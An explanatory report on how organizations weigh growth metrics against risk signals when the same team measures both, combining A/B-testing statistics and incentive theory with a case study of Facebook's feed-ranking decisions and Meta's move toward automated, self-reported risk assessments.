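# When one team is judged on growth and also reports risk: which measure wins

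## Why a growth number tends to beat a risk signal

Many organizations ask the same team to spread a product and to report any harm it does. The first job usually comes with a growth metric, a number that tracks adoption or income, such as daily users, revenue or deliveries. The second job produces risk signals, which are any evidence of possible harm, from a measured injury rate to a worry that an expert cannot quantify. Some testers had that kind of worry about an April 2025 ChatGPT update that users liked.

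A social app might judge the team that suggests new contacts on how many people come back each day. Better suggestions bring people back, but they also occasionally put someone in touch with a stalker. The team is best placed to notice this because it holds the data. It also decides which complaints count as caused by the feature and writes the summary that executives read before a wider release. Even if nobody on the team lies, the harm can look small on paper because the team defines it narrowly or because few victims find the complaint form.

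A team that is judged on growth and also reports risk is an example of what this report calls measurement capture, in which a unit comes to control how the organization defines, counts or reports the harm that unit may cause. It also occurs outside software, for instance where a factory picks and pays the auditor who checks its pollution. Whether the growth metric then outweighs the risk signal depends partly on pay and partly on statistics.

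### How a product team decides what to release

Software companies make many release decisions by experiment. In an A/B test, a company gives a random sample of users a changed product and compares their behaviour with that of the rest. Because the groups are chosen at random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the change.

One test can yield hundreds of numbers, so a company has to decide which of them to use to choose the winner. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (Jeunen, Baweja and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at the Indian social media company ShareChat, describes the common practice of judging which version is better by a "North Star" metric, such as long-term growth or revenue, and using most other metrics as supporting evidence. Microsoft's version of this metric is the overall evaluation criterion. According to *A dirty dozen*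 (Dmitriev and colleagues, 2017), a product should ideally have just one, which the company can measure during a short experiment and which also indicates long-term business value and user satisfaction.

Decision theory offers formal ways to weigh several outcomes against each other, but *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) rejects it as impractical for companies where many teams run experiments independently and can't each have a specialist. A single criterion at least gives every team an answer, but it still requires judgement. If the criterion is growth minus λ times harm, someone has to choose λ. A company that never discusses the choice is in effect setting λ to zero, which gives harm no weight.

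A team can also measure harm with a guardrail metric, a number that a change must not worsen beyond a set limit, whatever else it improves. But many guardrails protect the business. In a standard handbook on testing such changes, Kohavi, a veteran of Microsoft and Airbnb, and two co-authors teach readers to use guardrails "to protect key business goals". Mixpanel's *Guardrail metrics*, a guide from a company that sells analytics software, gives page-loading time as an example. A streaming service will avoid changes that slow its pages, even if they help in other ways.

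The results go to a launch review, where an organization decides whether to release a product or a model. Some reviews include a blocking evaluation, a test whose failure stops the launch. Reviewers only track the other tests, so they can weigh a bad result against a good growth figure and still approve the launch.

Sahar Massachi, co-founder of the Integrity Institute, an organization of people who work on platform safety, has described how this routine shapes a product over many launches. All teams at a platform test every change against a few shared top metrics, mostly of growth and engagement, so the product's settings gradually move towards those that maximize these metrics. When a trust and safety team then proposes a change to limit abuse or harm, it will almost always reduce growth somewhat. Even if the change is approved, any other team can then easily raise the metrics by reversing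 it, perhaps without knowing why it was made.

Massachi offers this as a quick theory, without data, and one part needs qualifying. Growth changes little near its best setting, just as a smooth hill is nearly flat at the top. If growth falls with the square of the distance from that setting while harm falls in proportion to the distance, a safety change one tenth as large prevents one tenth as much harm but loses only one hundredth as much growth. Small safety changes should therefore reduce growth very little, even on a heavily tuned product, though the theory does explain why they don't last.

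### What a test on a million users can detect

*Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) requires a metric to be sensitive, timely and measurable during the short run of the test. These requirements are sensible, and daily visits meet them easily. Measures of rare harms do not meet the sensitivity requirement, and slow harms may appear only after the test has ended.

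Suppose the contact-suggestion team tries a new version on one million users and keeps another million on the old one. On a given day, 50% of the old group and 50.2% of the new group return. Chance alone typically makes two groups of this size differ by about 0.07 percentage points (the standard error, √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000,000)). The 0.2-point rise is 2.8 times that. Statisticians call this ratio z and by convention treat a value beyond 1.96 as significant, because chance alone produces one that large in only about one test in twenty. The team can therefore report a clear improvement in the return rate.

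Suppose the new version also doubles the rate of some grave harm, say stalking by a suggested contact, from 1 to 2 in 100,000 users. That gives about 10 cases in the old group and 20 in the new. The standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of the total count, √30 or 5.5, so z is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, which misses the threshold. An exact test, which is better suited to small counts, gives a probability of about 0.10 that chance would produce a gap at least this wide. Yet if the company releases the new version to 500 million users, 10,000 people suffer the harm instead of 5,000.

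Both effects are real in this example. A test of this size, which few organizations can run, would detect the growth effect about four times in five and the harm a little less than half the time. To detect the harm four times in five, the team would need about 2.4 million users in each group. These figures assume that every victim reports the harm. If half of them do, the counts are 5 and 10, and z drops to 1.3.

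A reviewer does not have to read "not significant" as "no harm". The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about one case fewer per million users to about 21 more. At full scale, 21 more per million is over 10,000 people. If the review required the team to rule out a rise of more than 5 cases per million, it would stop this launch on the same data that passed under the usual rule. But that stricter rule would also stop a harmless change with 10 cases in each group, because the interval would still reach almost 9 extra cases per million. For rare harms, who has the burden of proof often decides the outcome before anyone looks at the data.

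Small increases also compound. If twenty successive launches each raise the rate of harm by 10%, the rate ends up almost seven times as high, even though no single test comes near the threshold. A company can catch this only by keeping one group of users on the old product throughout. Growth teams have reason to dislike that, because those users miss every improvement.

Harms that nobody has counted are also at a disadvantage against a growth number. *Does counting change what counts* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments in which about 23,000 participants made choices involving a trade-off, for example between two employees with different strengths. The researchers varied which side of the trade-off appeared as a number, and participants shifted towards the option that did better on that side. Chicago Booth's summary, *To sway someone's decision, use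 numbers*, advises presenters who cannot quantify one side to stress how large it is, or their audience may drift towards "potentially less diagnostic numeric information". A launch reviewer with years of practice may resist this pull better than people making one-off choices in an experiment, but has also spent those years in a company that rewards people who bring numbers.

### Why effort goes to the better-measured task

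Poor measurement does more damage when pay depends on it. The standard economic account is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which begins with a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to focus on whatever the test covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

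In the model an employer wants a worker to put effort t₁ into one task and t₂ into another. The employer cannot see effort. What the employer sees is a pair of noisy measures, x₁ and x₂, each equal to the effort on that task plus a random error, and the worker's pay is

a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

where a is a fixed wage and b₁ and b₂ are bonus rates. For the contact-suggestion team, x₁ could be returning users and x₂ some measure of safety. The worker's cost of effort depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂, so time on one task comes out of time for the other.

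The worker's next hour earns b₁ if spent on growth and b₂ if spent on safety, and it takes the same effort either way. If b₁ is even slightly larger, the worker spends every hour on growth. The worker will divide the time only if the two rates are equal.

The employer could make the two bonus rates equal by raising b₂, but noise makes that expensive, because workers dislike uncertain income and the employer has to compensate them for it. In the model, the compensation is ½r(b₁²σ₁² + b₂²σ₂²), where r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the errors in the two measures. A safety measure that compares 10 cases with 20 has a large σ₂², so a high bonus on it would make pay depend largely on chance. Since the rates have to be equal and b₂ has to be low, the employer has to lower b₁.

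A simple version shows by how much. Say both tasks are necessary, an hour properly divided between them is worth p, and each further hour of effort raises the worker's marginal cost by c. The best common bonus rate is then

b = p / (1 + rc(σ₁² + σ₂²)).

If p and rc are both 1 and the growth metric has an error variance of 0.25, the best rate for growth alone is 1 / 1.25, or 0.8. Adding a safety task with an error variance of 3.75 lowers the best rate for both tasks to 1 / 5, or 0.2. As the safety measure's error variance grows, that rate approaches zero, however precise the growth metric is.

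Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the extreme case with a home-renovation contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the contractor takes care. If a careless job is worth nothing, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. They assume that people will willingly do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. The conclusion would not hold if staff did nothing without a bonus, but then it would be hard to explain why fixed salaries are so common.

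Where the tasks compete less completely for the worker's time, the conclusion softens. If nobody can measure safety work, the best growth bonus is proportional to

B₁ − B₂(C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on growth and safety, respectively. The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's cost function, is how much safety effort the worker drops for each added unit of growth effort. The employer should base the growth bonus on the value of growth minus the value of the safety work it displaces. If the displaced work is worth more than the growth, the best bonus is zero or below. If the two tasks make each other easier, the fraction is negative and a growth bonus increases safety work.

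The employer can also redesign the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyze a case with two identical workers and many small tasks. In the best arrangement, the workers share no tasks. One gets all the easily measured tasks, with strong bonuses, and the other gets the hard-to-measure ones, with weaker bonuses and a lighter load. In the social app, this would mean paying one team a bonus for growth and making somebody else responsible for safety, on a salary.

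They acknowledge that this "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed". It assumes that the employer can split tasks at will, but some tasks can't be split. For example, the same code that ranks contact suggestions determines which users come back and which ones meet a stalker. They also cite evidence that in the electronic components industry, difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own salespeople instead of using independent agents. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales as an incentive, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus on sales or profit. Both patterns fit the idea that firms weaken incentives when something valuable is hard to measure, but neither involves people reporting on harm they caused themselves.

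Measurement capture makes the problem worse than the model implies. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly treat the measures as noisy but not manipulated. If the team produces the safety measure, x₂, itself, an hour spent narrowing the definition of stalking may improve x₂ more than an hour spent preventing stalking, and a bonus on x₂ rewards both. Adding a safety target to a growth team's goals can therefore improve the reported figure without improving safety.

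Writers outside formal economics had noticed this earlier. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 article, argued that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or pretend to, often to the near exclusion of everything else. Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. This is now known as Campbell's law. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her pupils answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own rating. Goodhart's law, a similar idea from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 article on British monetary policy, is popularly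 stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..."

These adages don't show how quickly a metric becomes unreliable, and they apply to growth metrics as much as to harm counts. A team can raise daily visits by sending pointless notifications, for example. But inflated growth figures eventually stop matching the company's revenue, while an understated count of harm may not conflict with anything that people inside the company look at.

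A flat salary alone doesn't solve the problem either. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticizes accounting research after Kerr for reducing the reward system to incentive pay and neglecting the other levers companies use. Those levers include promotion and applause at a company meeting when a chart goes up.

### Why one searcher finds too little on either side

A launch review needs evidence of both benefit and harm. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why a single investigator tends to be bad at finding both, even one who has no preference between them. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) gives a compact version of the argument, which also applies to the social app.

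Suppose the new contact feature is in a limited trial. An executive should expand it if there is evidence only of benefit, withdraw it if there is evidence only of harm, and otherwise continue the trial unchanged. Investigating either benefit or harm takes an investigator effort K and yields hard evidence with probability x. The executive can't check the effort or the evidence well enough to base a contract on either, so the investigator's pay can depend only on the decision.

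Suppose the executive pays one investigator a bonus w whenever the decision moves away from the status quo, in either direction. Each search costs the investigator K and succeeds with probability x. Searching one side earns xw on average. Searching both earns 2x(1 − x)w, because the investigator gets the bonus only if exactly one search succeeds. The second search adds x(1 − 2x)w, since it may turn up something that cancels the first. If x is 0.4, the first search is worth 0.4w to the investigator and the second 0.08w, a fifth as much. To get both done, the executive has to offer a bonus of 12.5K, and pays 6K on average for work that costs 2K. If x is one half or more, no bonus is large enough, because the second search doesn't increase the investigator's expected pay.

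Two advocates solve this cheaply, because together they find evidence that an impartial investigator would not bother to look for. One earns a bonus only if the executive expands the feature, and the other only if the executive withdraws it. Each wins with probability 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, so a bonus of about 4.2K is enough to make each of them search. The executive pays about 2K in total, on average.

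A growth team is in a worse position than the lone investigator because it gains only from expansion. If it looks only for benefits, it gets its expansion with probability 0.4. If it also looks for harm, it spends another K and cuts that probability to 0.24. Raising the launch bonus makes looking for harm even less attractive.

The theory is limited here because Beniers and colleagues assume that nobody can forge or conceal evidence, and concealment is a large part of measurement capture. They cite earlier work on concealment by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in which a decision-maker who takes reports at face value is more likely to learn the truth when several parties with opposed interests report. Beniers and colleagues add a point about timing. When two advocates search at once and one succeeds early, the other may see little point in continuing. If they take turns, the executive can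 set the second advocate's reward based on what the first found. Many European governments prepare budgets this way, with spending ministries making their case before the finance ministry looks for cuts. Taking turns makes the decision slower or the search thinner, which matters more to a company racing a competitor than to a finance ministry.

### The case for keeping both jobs in one team

So far the theory favours separation. There is a serious case on the other side, and some of it comes from the same economists.

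The people who build a product know things about it that an outside reviewer will take months to learn, if they ever do. An engineer who has spent a year on contact suggestions knows which signals the ranking uses and which of them could reveal a victim's new address. That knowledge helps with both growth and safety, which is the case where C₁₂ is negative in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula. If studying why users leave also teaches the team how users get hurt, then a growth bonus also encourages some safety work, and moving safety to another department loses that benefit. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that the simpler model behind their advice on job design excludes this possibility by assumption.

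A team responsible for both growth and risk can also drop a dangerous design in the first week, when it would lose only an afternoon's work. A separate risk unit often doesn't see the product until the launch review, when the work is done and the date has been announced. Its objection may be just as sound, but acting on it then would waste far more work and could delay the launch.

Separate teams also work against each other. Mixpanel quotes Airbnb's engineers on how teams judge a launch by different criteria: the Trust team cares about identifying fraud, another team wants people to discover its product on the homepage, and an experiment that helps one team's numbers can hurt another's. In the reversal that Massachi describes, teams undo a safety change because its benefit appears only in another team's metric. A team responsible for both metrics would at least see that benefit disappear.

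Rivals may also talk to each other less openly. Beniers and colleagues cite a result by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel that communication improves as the aims of the two sides converge. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, model an adviser who wants the same thing as the decision-maker but starts from a different opinion about the facts. In their model, the wider the difference of opinion, the harder the adviser works to find evidence, but the less of it the adviser discloses. A sceptical outside risk team would therefore find more evidence than a like-minded team inside the product group, but share less of what it found.

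The arguments from expertise and timing for integrating the two roles are strong when the team's job is to prevent harm. They are much weaker when its job is to report harm to people who might then cancel the product, because a team can know a great deal and pass on very little of it. A company can also divide the work, so that the people who build the product fix the harms and someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch counts them. The models don't provide evidence on whether that division would hold under deadline pressure.

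### Four questions for every case

Job titles and organization charts show little about how a company weighs growth against risk. A company can have a large safety department and still leave every important decision to the growth team. Four questions give a better picture of how an organization really works, and they apply to banks and aircraft makers as well as social platforms.

1. Who owns the growth metric? The owner is whoever gains when the number rises, whether through a bonus, a promotion or a bigger budget next year.

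2. Who owns the risk number? Here the reporting line matters, meaning the chain of managers who set a unit's goals, pay and promotion. A risk team whose reporting line ends with the head of growth has much the same incentives as the growth team, one step removed.

3. Who defines the risk number? Social platforms often publish prevalence, the share of content views that break the platform's own rules, as the platform estimates it. A harm that breaks no rule adds nothing to prevalence, so whoever writes the rules also decides in part how much harm there is to report.

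4. Who can stop the launch? A risk team may have the right to send a memo, or it may run a blocking evaluation that holds the release until the product passes. Even a formal power to block is worth little if its holder has never used it, or if an executive can waive the test on the afternoon before the release.

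## Facebook's feed: safety changes tested against engagement

Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in May 2021, copied thousands of pages of the company's internal research and memos and gave them to Congress, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the press. Outsiders can use these documents to follow some of Facebook's safety proposals from experiment to decision. Many of the documents concern the News Feed, the ranked list of posts that people see when they open Facebook. The company, renamed Meta later in 2021, disputes the picture they give.

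### What the feed's main metric rewarded

In late 2017 people were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before, and Facebook's data scientists never worked out exactly why. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, by the CNN reporter Metz, describes how the company settled that December on a new way to rank the feed, which would favour posts that prompted "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. When Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced the change in January 2018, he presented it as a sacrifice, saying he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to get more value from that time.

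The metric was a points system, described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on Haugen's documents. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the score depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

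Before multipliers, a holiday photo with 100 likes and two good comments would score 160. A provocative post with 10 likes, 20 angry reactions and 30 long comments from people arguing would score 1,010. Facebook adjusted the weights over the years and eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. According to Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'*, it did so because users disliked seeing angry reactions, not because of their effect on society.

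Another component, "downstream MSI", moved a post up the feed if the algorithm predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again.

The change did what the business needed. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day, while time spent declined as Zuckerberg had predicted. But signs of risk appeared within months. In repeated surveys that summer, many users felt their feeds had got worse. In the fall Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his most divisive posts were the ones going viral. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers passed on an estimate from a Polish political party's social media team that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm.

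An ordinary A/B test would probably miss what happened in Poland, because a party publishes the same posts for both groups of users. If those posts become nastier, both groups see them, and the difference between the groups stays small. Removing the reward for only 1% of users would likewise understate the benefit of removing it for everyone, since no party will change its tone for 1% of its audience. Facebook's experiments therefore probably understated both the harm MSI caused through publishers and the benefit of weakening it.

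### Who measured the harm and who decided

Formally, Facebook kept growth and risk apart, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of job design recommends. Guy Rosen, a vice president, oversaw the integrity division, while John Hegeman ran the News Feed. Samidh Chakrabarti led Civic Integrity, a group dedicated to elections and political harm. The group had grown out of a product team that built election-day reminders. According to Bloomberg News' *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content*, Zuckerberg at first gave it no extra staff for its new duties.

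The growth team had better access to Facebook's top executives. A 2021 Bloomberg column reprinted by Asharq Al-Awsat describes it as practically part of the executive suite, with at least two of its leaders in Zuckerberg's inner circle. Its "North Star" was the number of people who used Facebook each day. Alex Schultz, another of its leaders, treated that number as a measure of safety too. In 2019 he cited a recovery in users in some Western markets as a sign that the company was getting rid of toxic content, although harmful posts that bring people back would also raise the number.

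The integrity teams could measure harm and propose a fix, but they had to explain how it might affect growth and engagement. In Senate testimony, transcribed in Rev's *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies on Children & Social Media Use* (2021), Haugen said that the growth and integrity sides rarely mixed and that new growth projects regularly undid safety changes, as Massachi also describes. Even when a fix stayed in place, the ranking system could outweigh it. An October 2019 internal report raised the concern that demoting a harmful post by 90% would achieve little if other parts of the algorithm had amplified it hundreds of times. A post boosted 200-fold and then demoted by 90% would still get 20 times its original exposure.

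It is less clear how far pay reinforced all this. Haugen told the senators that Facebook tied bonuses to MSI, so a change that lowered the metric would have cost many people money. She stressed that this was only an interpretation she and Jeff Horwitz of the Journal had come up with to explain Zuckerberg's decisions. In The Irish Times' *Facebook after the whistleblower*, a former employee who spoke to the Financial Times similarly said that product managers were rewarded for increasing engagement and user numbers. Neither gave a formula for the rewards or explained how Facebook rated the integrity staff.

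Zuckerberg has denied to Congress that Facebook ever aimed to increase the time people spend on their feeds, as Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin note in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. His denial doesn't settle the question about bonuses, because the MSI metric counts interactions rather than time spent.

### How staff tested a safety change

Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal note from a team working on violence in unstable countries, sets out a typical test. The team wanted to compare three changes:

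- slowing down posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares
- showing a post to fewer people once it was two or more reshares away from its author
- removing downstream MSI from the ranking of all posts, not just those about politics and health

None of these requires software to judge what a post says, so they can work in languages where Facebook's detection is poor. Each would run for a month on 1% of users in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States, with another 1% as a control group. The team would look at inflammatory content and misinformation, and at "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions". A session is one visit to Facebook.

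Tests on this scale can detect tiny losses of engagement. More than two billion people used the feed in 2020, so a test group of 1% would have about 20 million people. If half of the people in each of two such groups return on a given day, the standard error of the difference in return rates is 0.016 percentage points, and a drop of just over 0.03 points is statistically significant. A change that demotes popular posts could easily cause a drop that large. It was therefore often clear whether a safety change reduced engagement, and someone had to decide how much of a reduction was acceptable.

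### The April 2020 memo

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. The integrity team estimated that this could reduce misinformation significantly. Haugen says Facebook turned the idea down because it would have left less content in the system. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, told Bloomberg that the company does limit deep reshares, but sparingly, because doing so suppresses harmless posts as much as false ones. His objection is fair. In a comment on the *Big Levers* note, an employee wrote that Facebook had introduced the limits in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and seen less inflammatory content.

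Data scientists next tested reducing the influence of downstream MSI on posts about politics and health. Early results showed that this reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then presented Zuckerberg with several more proposals, including extending the change to other kinds of posts.

Her April 2020 memo to colleagues after the meeting is the best-known document in the collection. She wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing but doubted that they could "go broad", and that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

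MSI was now a guardrail metric for safety work. Under the rule that Stepanov reported, a change that cut misinformation in half would fail if it reduced MSI by a "material" amount. A company that weighed growth against harm, even with a low weight on harm, would accept a loss of engagement if the safety gain were large enough. The rule also didn't say how large a loss was material, which gave whoever interpreted it a good deal of power.

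Haugen's Senate testimony was harsher than the memo. She said that Zuckerberg refused to remove downstream MSI, even just in countries at risk of violence, if doing so had any effect on the overall metric. "Any" is a stricter condition than "material", but Hagey and Horwitz write that Facebook was already making changes in a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. The memo is better evidence than the testimony, though it is still one manager's account of what her chief executive said. Facebook denies that Zuckerberg blocked a fix for hateful content to protect engagement, and points to changes that took effect in September 2020.

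It is hard to say how much harm the decision left in place. Hagey and Horwitz report the direction of the early tests but no percentage, and the *Big Levers* note calls the effects of all three changes "proven" without giving their size. The existing change for politics and health probably reached fewer posts than it appeared to. It applied only to posts that software identified as being about those topics, and Haugen testified that the software missed 80 to 90% of the posts that were. The *Big Levers* team said it wanted to include every post because coverage was poor in many at-risk countries.

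### The "bad for the world" test

Later that year another team asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. The team trained an algorithm to predict which posts users would call bad and demoted those posts in the feed, according to the New York Times article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020).

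With the first version, people saw fewer objectionable posts but also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote in its internal summary, adding that this was why it tried something else. The second version demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. More objectionable material stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

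It seems no executive had to reject the stronger version, because the team redesigned the change on its own after seeing the number of sessions. An outsider counting vetoes would miss this case, and couldn't know how many other proposals Facebook's engineers weakened or never made because they knew what a reviewer would ask.

The compromise also makes some technical sense. Suppose the first version demotes 100 posts at full strength and the second demotes 200 posts at half strength. If the loss of engagement rises with the square of the strength, as it roughly should near the top of a growth curve, the second version loses half as much engagement for the same total demotion. It does less good if the added posts are less harmful than the original ones, which fits the result Roose and colleagues describe, though they give no figures for either version. The measure of harm only predicted users'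 opinions, so a popular lie might have scored well.

Osborne replied that Facebook never makes a News Feed change "solely" because of its effect on time spent, and that the people talking to the Times had no authority over decisions. Both statements can be true of this test. The metric that fell was sessions, not time spent, and a fall in sessions can determine which version Facebook chooses even if Facebook also considers other factors.

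### Growth of groups, and politics

Haugen was present for a similar decision at Civic Integrity's launch review, which met for about two hours every Thursday. In the *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen* (2021), conducted by the House committee investigating the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, she describes a loophole identified in an August 2020 document. When Facebook took down a violent group, its administrators could start a new one under the same name, and the system would treat it as having a clean record. Those at the meeting decided that aggressive action wasn't feasible because it would slightly slow the growth of groups. New groups need members quickly, or their founders may lose interest. If her account is right, growth took priority even in the integrity team's own review. Haugen was not sure what happened afterwards, but had heard second-hand that Facebook might have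 done something.

Some safety tools also met political objections, employees told Roose and colleagues. They said policy executives had vetoed "correct the record", a tool that would have notified people who had interacted with false news, because most of the notifications would have gone to people who shared stories from right-wing sites. Another tool detected "hate bait", posts that attract hateful comments without breaking the rules, and employees said similar worries had limited its use to groups. Rosen disputed both accounts. He said that "correct the record" had worked less well than hoped, and that the hate bait detector could punish publishers for what their followers wrote or let hostile users suppress a page by flooding it with abuse.

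Some staff attributed these decisions to the reporting line. In an internal memo, a Facebook employee argued for making content policy independent of public policy, the department that deals with governments. Members of the content team had told the employee that they felt pressure to please policymakers, which they blamed on the two teams answering to the same leadership. So even if Facebook had dropped MSI from its launch decisions, some of these proposals might still have failed.

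### The end of Civic Integrity as a separate group

In December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, Facebook broke up its Civic Integrity team of about 300 people and moved them into a larger organization, Central Integrity, under Rosen. Heath, a reporter at The Information who saw the internal memos, wrote that Chakrabarti was on leave and expected to look for another role when he returned.

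Members of the group had taken an informal oath to serve "the people's interest first, not Facebook's", according to a TIME cover story reproduced on the American Power Blog (2021). Haugen told the Senate that the group's dissolution convinced her the company would not fix its problems without outside help. Rosen told TIME that Facebook had integrated the group into a larger team rather than disbanding it, so that methods developed for elections could also help with subjects such as health.

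The merger removed a leader whose whole job was addressing civic harm, although a merger can spread expertise and the group had little control over the feed before. One former member told TIME that the remaining teams had much less power to make changes, and that this hampered Facebook's response to the Capitol attack five weeks later. Monika Bickert, the head of content policy, disagreed, saying in a CNN interview posted by Media Matters that the safety measures for the election had continued through March.

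The evidence on staffing is thin. Haugen said that six months after the merger, all seven people in her new unit, most of them from Civic Integrity, had left it within six weeks of one another. By 2022 about 60 people at Meta worked mainly on elections, according to Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*, while the 2020 election team had drawn on more than 300. Other employees still split their time between elections and different projects, so the real drop was probably smaller than the difference between these figures.

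### What Facebook said in its defence

Bickert told the Associated Press, "We do not and we have not prioritized engagement over safety" (Ortutay, 2021, *Facebook internal documents show a company struggling to protect users*). Facebook called Haugen's documents a "curated selection" out of millions and accused journalists of cherry-picking quotes. It also said it had invested $13 billion in safety and had over 40,000 people working on it.

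The complaint about selection is partly justified, because Haugen searched the company's internal forum for posts by integrity researchers, who had more reason to write at length about a fix that failed than about one that went through smoothly. However many other documents exist, hers can show that engagement took priority in particular cases, though not how often. Brian Boland, a former vice president who left in 2020 over his concerns about polarization, reviewed some of the papers and told CBS News that they matched his experience. The spending figures have little bearing on the dispute, since a company can pay thousands of people to remove bad posts and still refuse to change the ranking that spreads them.

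Facebook did make changes that probably reduced engagement. After the 2020 election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to news publishers' quality scores, which made mainstream outlets more visible and highly partisan pages less so. Some employees wanted to keep this "nicer news feed", but Rosen said the company had never planned to make it permanent. Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a 2021 memo to staff, defends reversing such emergency measures. It compares them to closing every road in a town because of a threat in one neighbourhood, and says limits on live video had affected ordinary posts unrelated to the election.

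The same memo lists measures that Facebook kept for good, including no longer recommending civic, political or newly created groups. This was a real concession, because groups depend on recommendations for new members, and it partly addressed the kind of problem that Haugen had seen go unfixed in the launch review. In August 2021 Facebook also said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content, which was close to what Stepanov's team had proposed nearly a year and a half earlier. Facebook gave no engagement figures for these changes, so outsiders can't tell whether it had begun to accept material losses in engagement or had found changes that caused only small ones.

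Safety proposals can also fail. In one project, staff hid like counts to try to improve users' well-being. The effect was negligible, and advertising performance fell. A company that adopted every such idea without testing it would take losses on many that did nothing.

Later research partly supports Facebook. In three experiments during the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta altered the feeds of consenting users for three months. The changes greatly affected what users saw and how much they engaged, but did not notably affect their political attitudes, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Kim, Lazer and colleagues (2026) found that average US users saw relatively little from sources that repeatedly published misinformation,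 and that exposure was highly concentrated.

These results make it harder to blame the feed for American polarization. They are weaker evidence about the harms that worried the integrity teams most. A small group with heavy exposure may be enough to organize violence, and neither study covers Ethiopia or Myanmar. Like Facebook's own tests, the experiments also had too few participants to give parties and publishers a reason to change what they posted.

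### Product teams assess their own launches

In September 2022, while cutting costs, Meta shut down the team responsible for identifying ethical problems with its products, as Taylor (2022) reported in Fortune. Meta's reviewers still had to approve product updates for privacy and other risks before a full release. A 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required the privacy reviews.

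That began to change in the spring of 2025. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR report based on internal documents, describes a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and usually receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then confirm that it had met those requirements. Human review, previously the default, would happen only in some cases, such as when a project involved new risks or the team asked for it.

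Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and keeping human experts for "novel and complex issues". But the documents show that it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, saw a case for automation because it could reduce duplicated work and people can only review so much. She added that humans needed to check the systems.

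This arrangement is much closer to measurement capture than the feed disputes of 2020 were. In those disputes, a separate team found the harm and described it clearly, and executives decided the fix wasn't worth the tradeoff. Under the new process, the people launching a product also describe its risks. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch, and Zvika Krieger, its director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that they aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't reward them for protecting privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. If nobody on a team realizes that a new sharing feature could help a stalker, the team will describe it in the questionnaire as a routine update, and even a perfectly accurate AI system will approve it.

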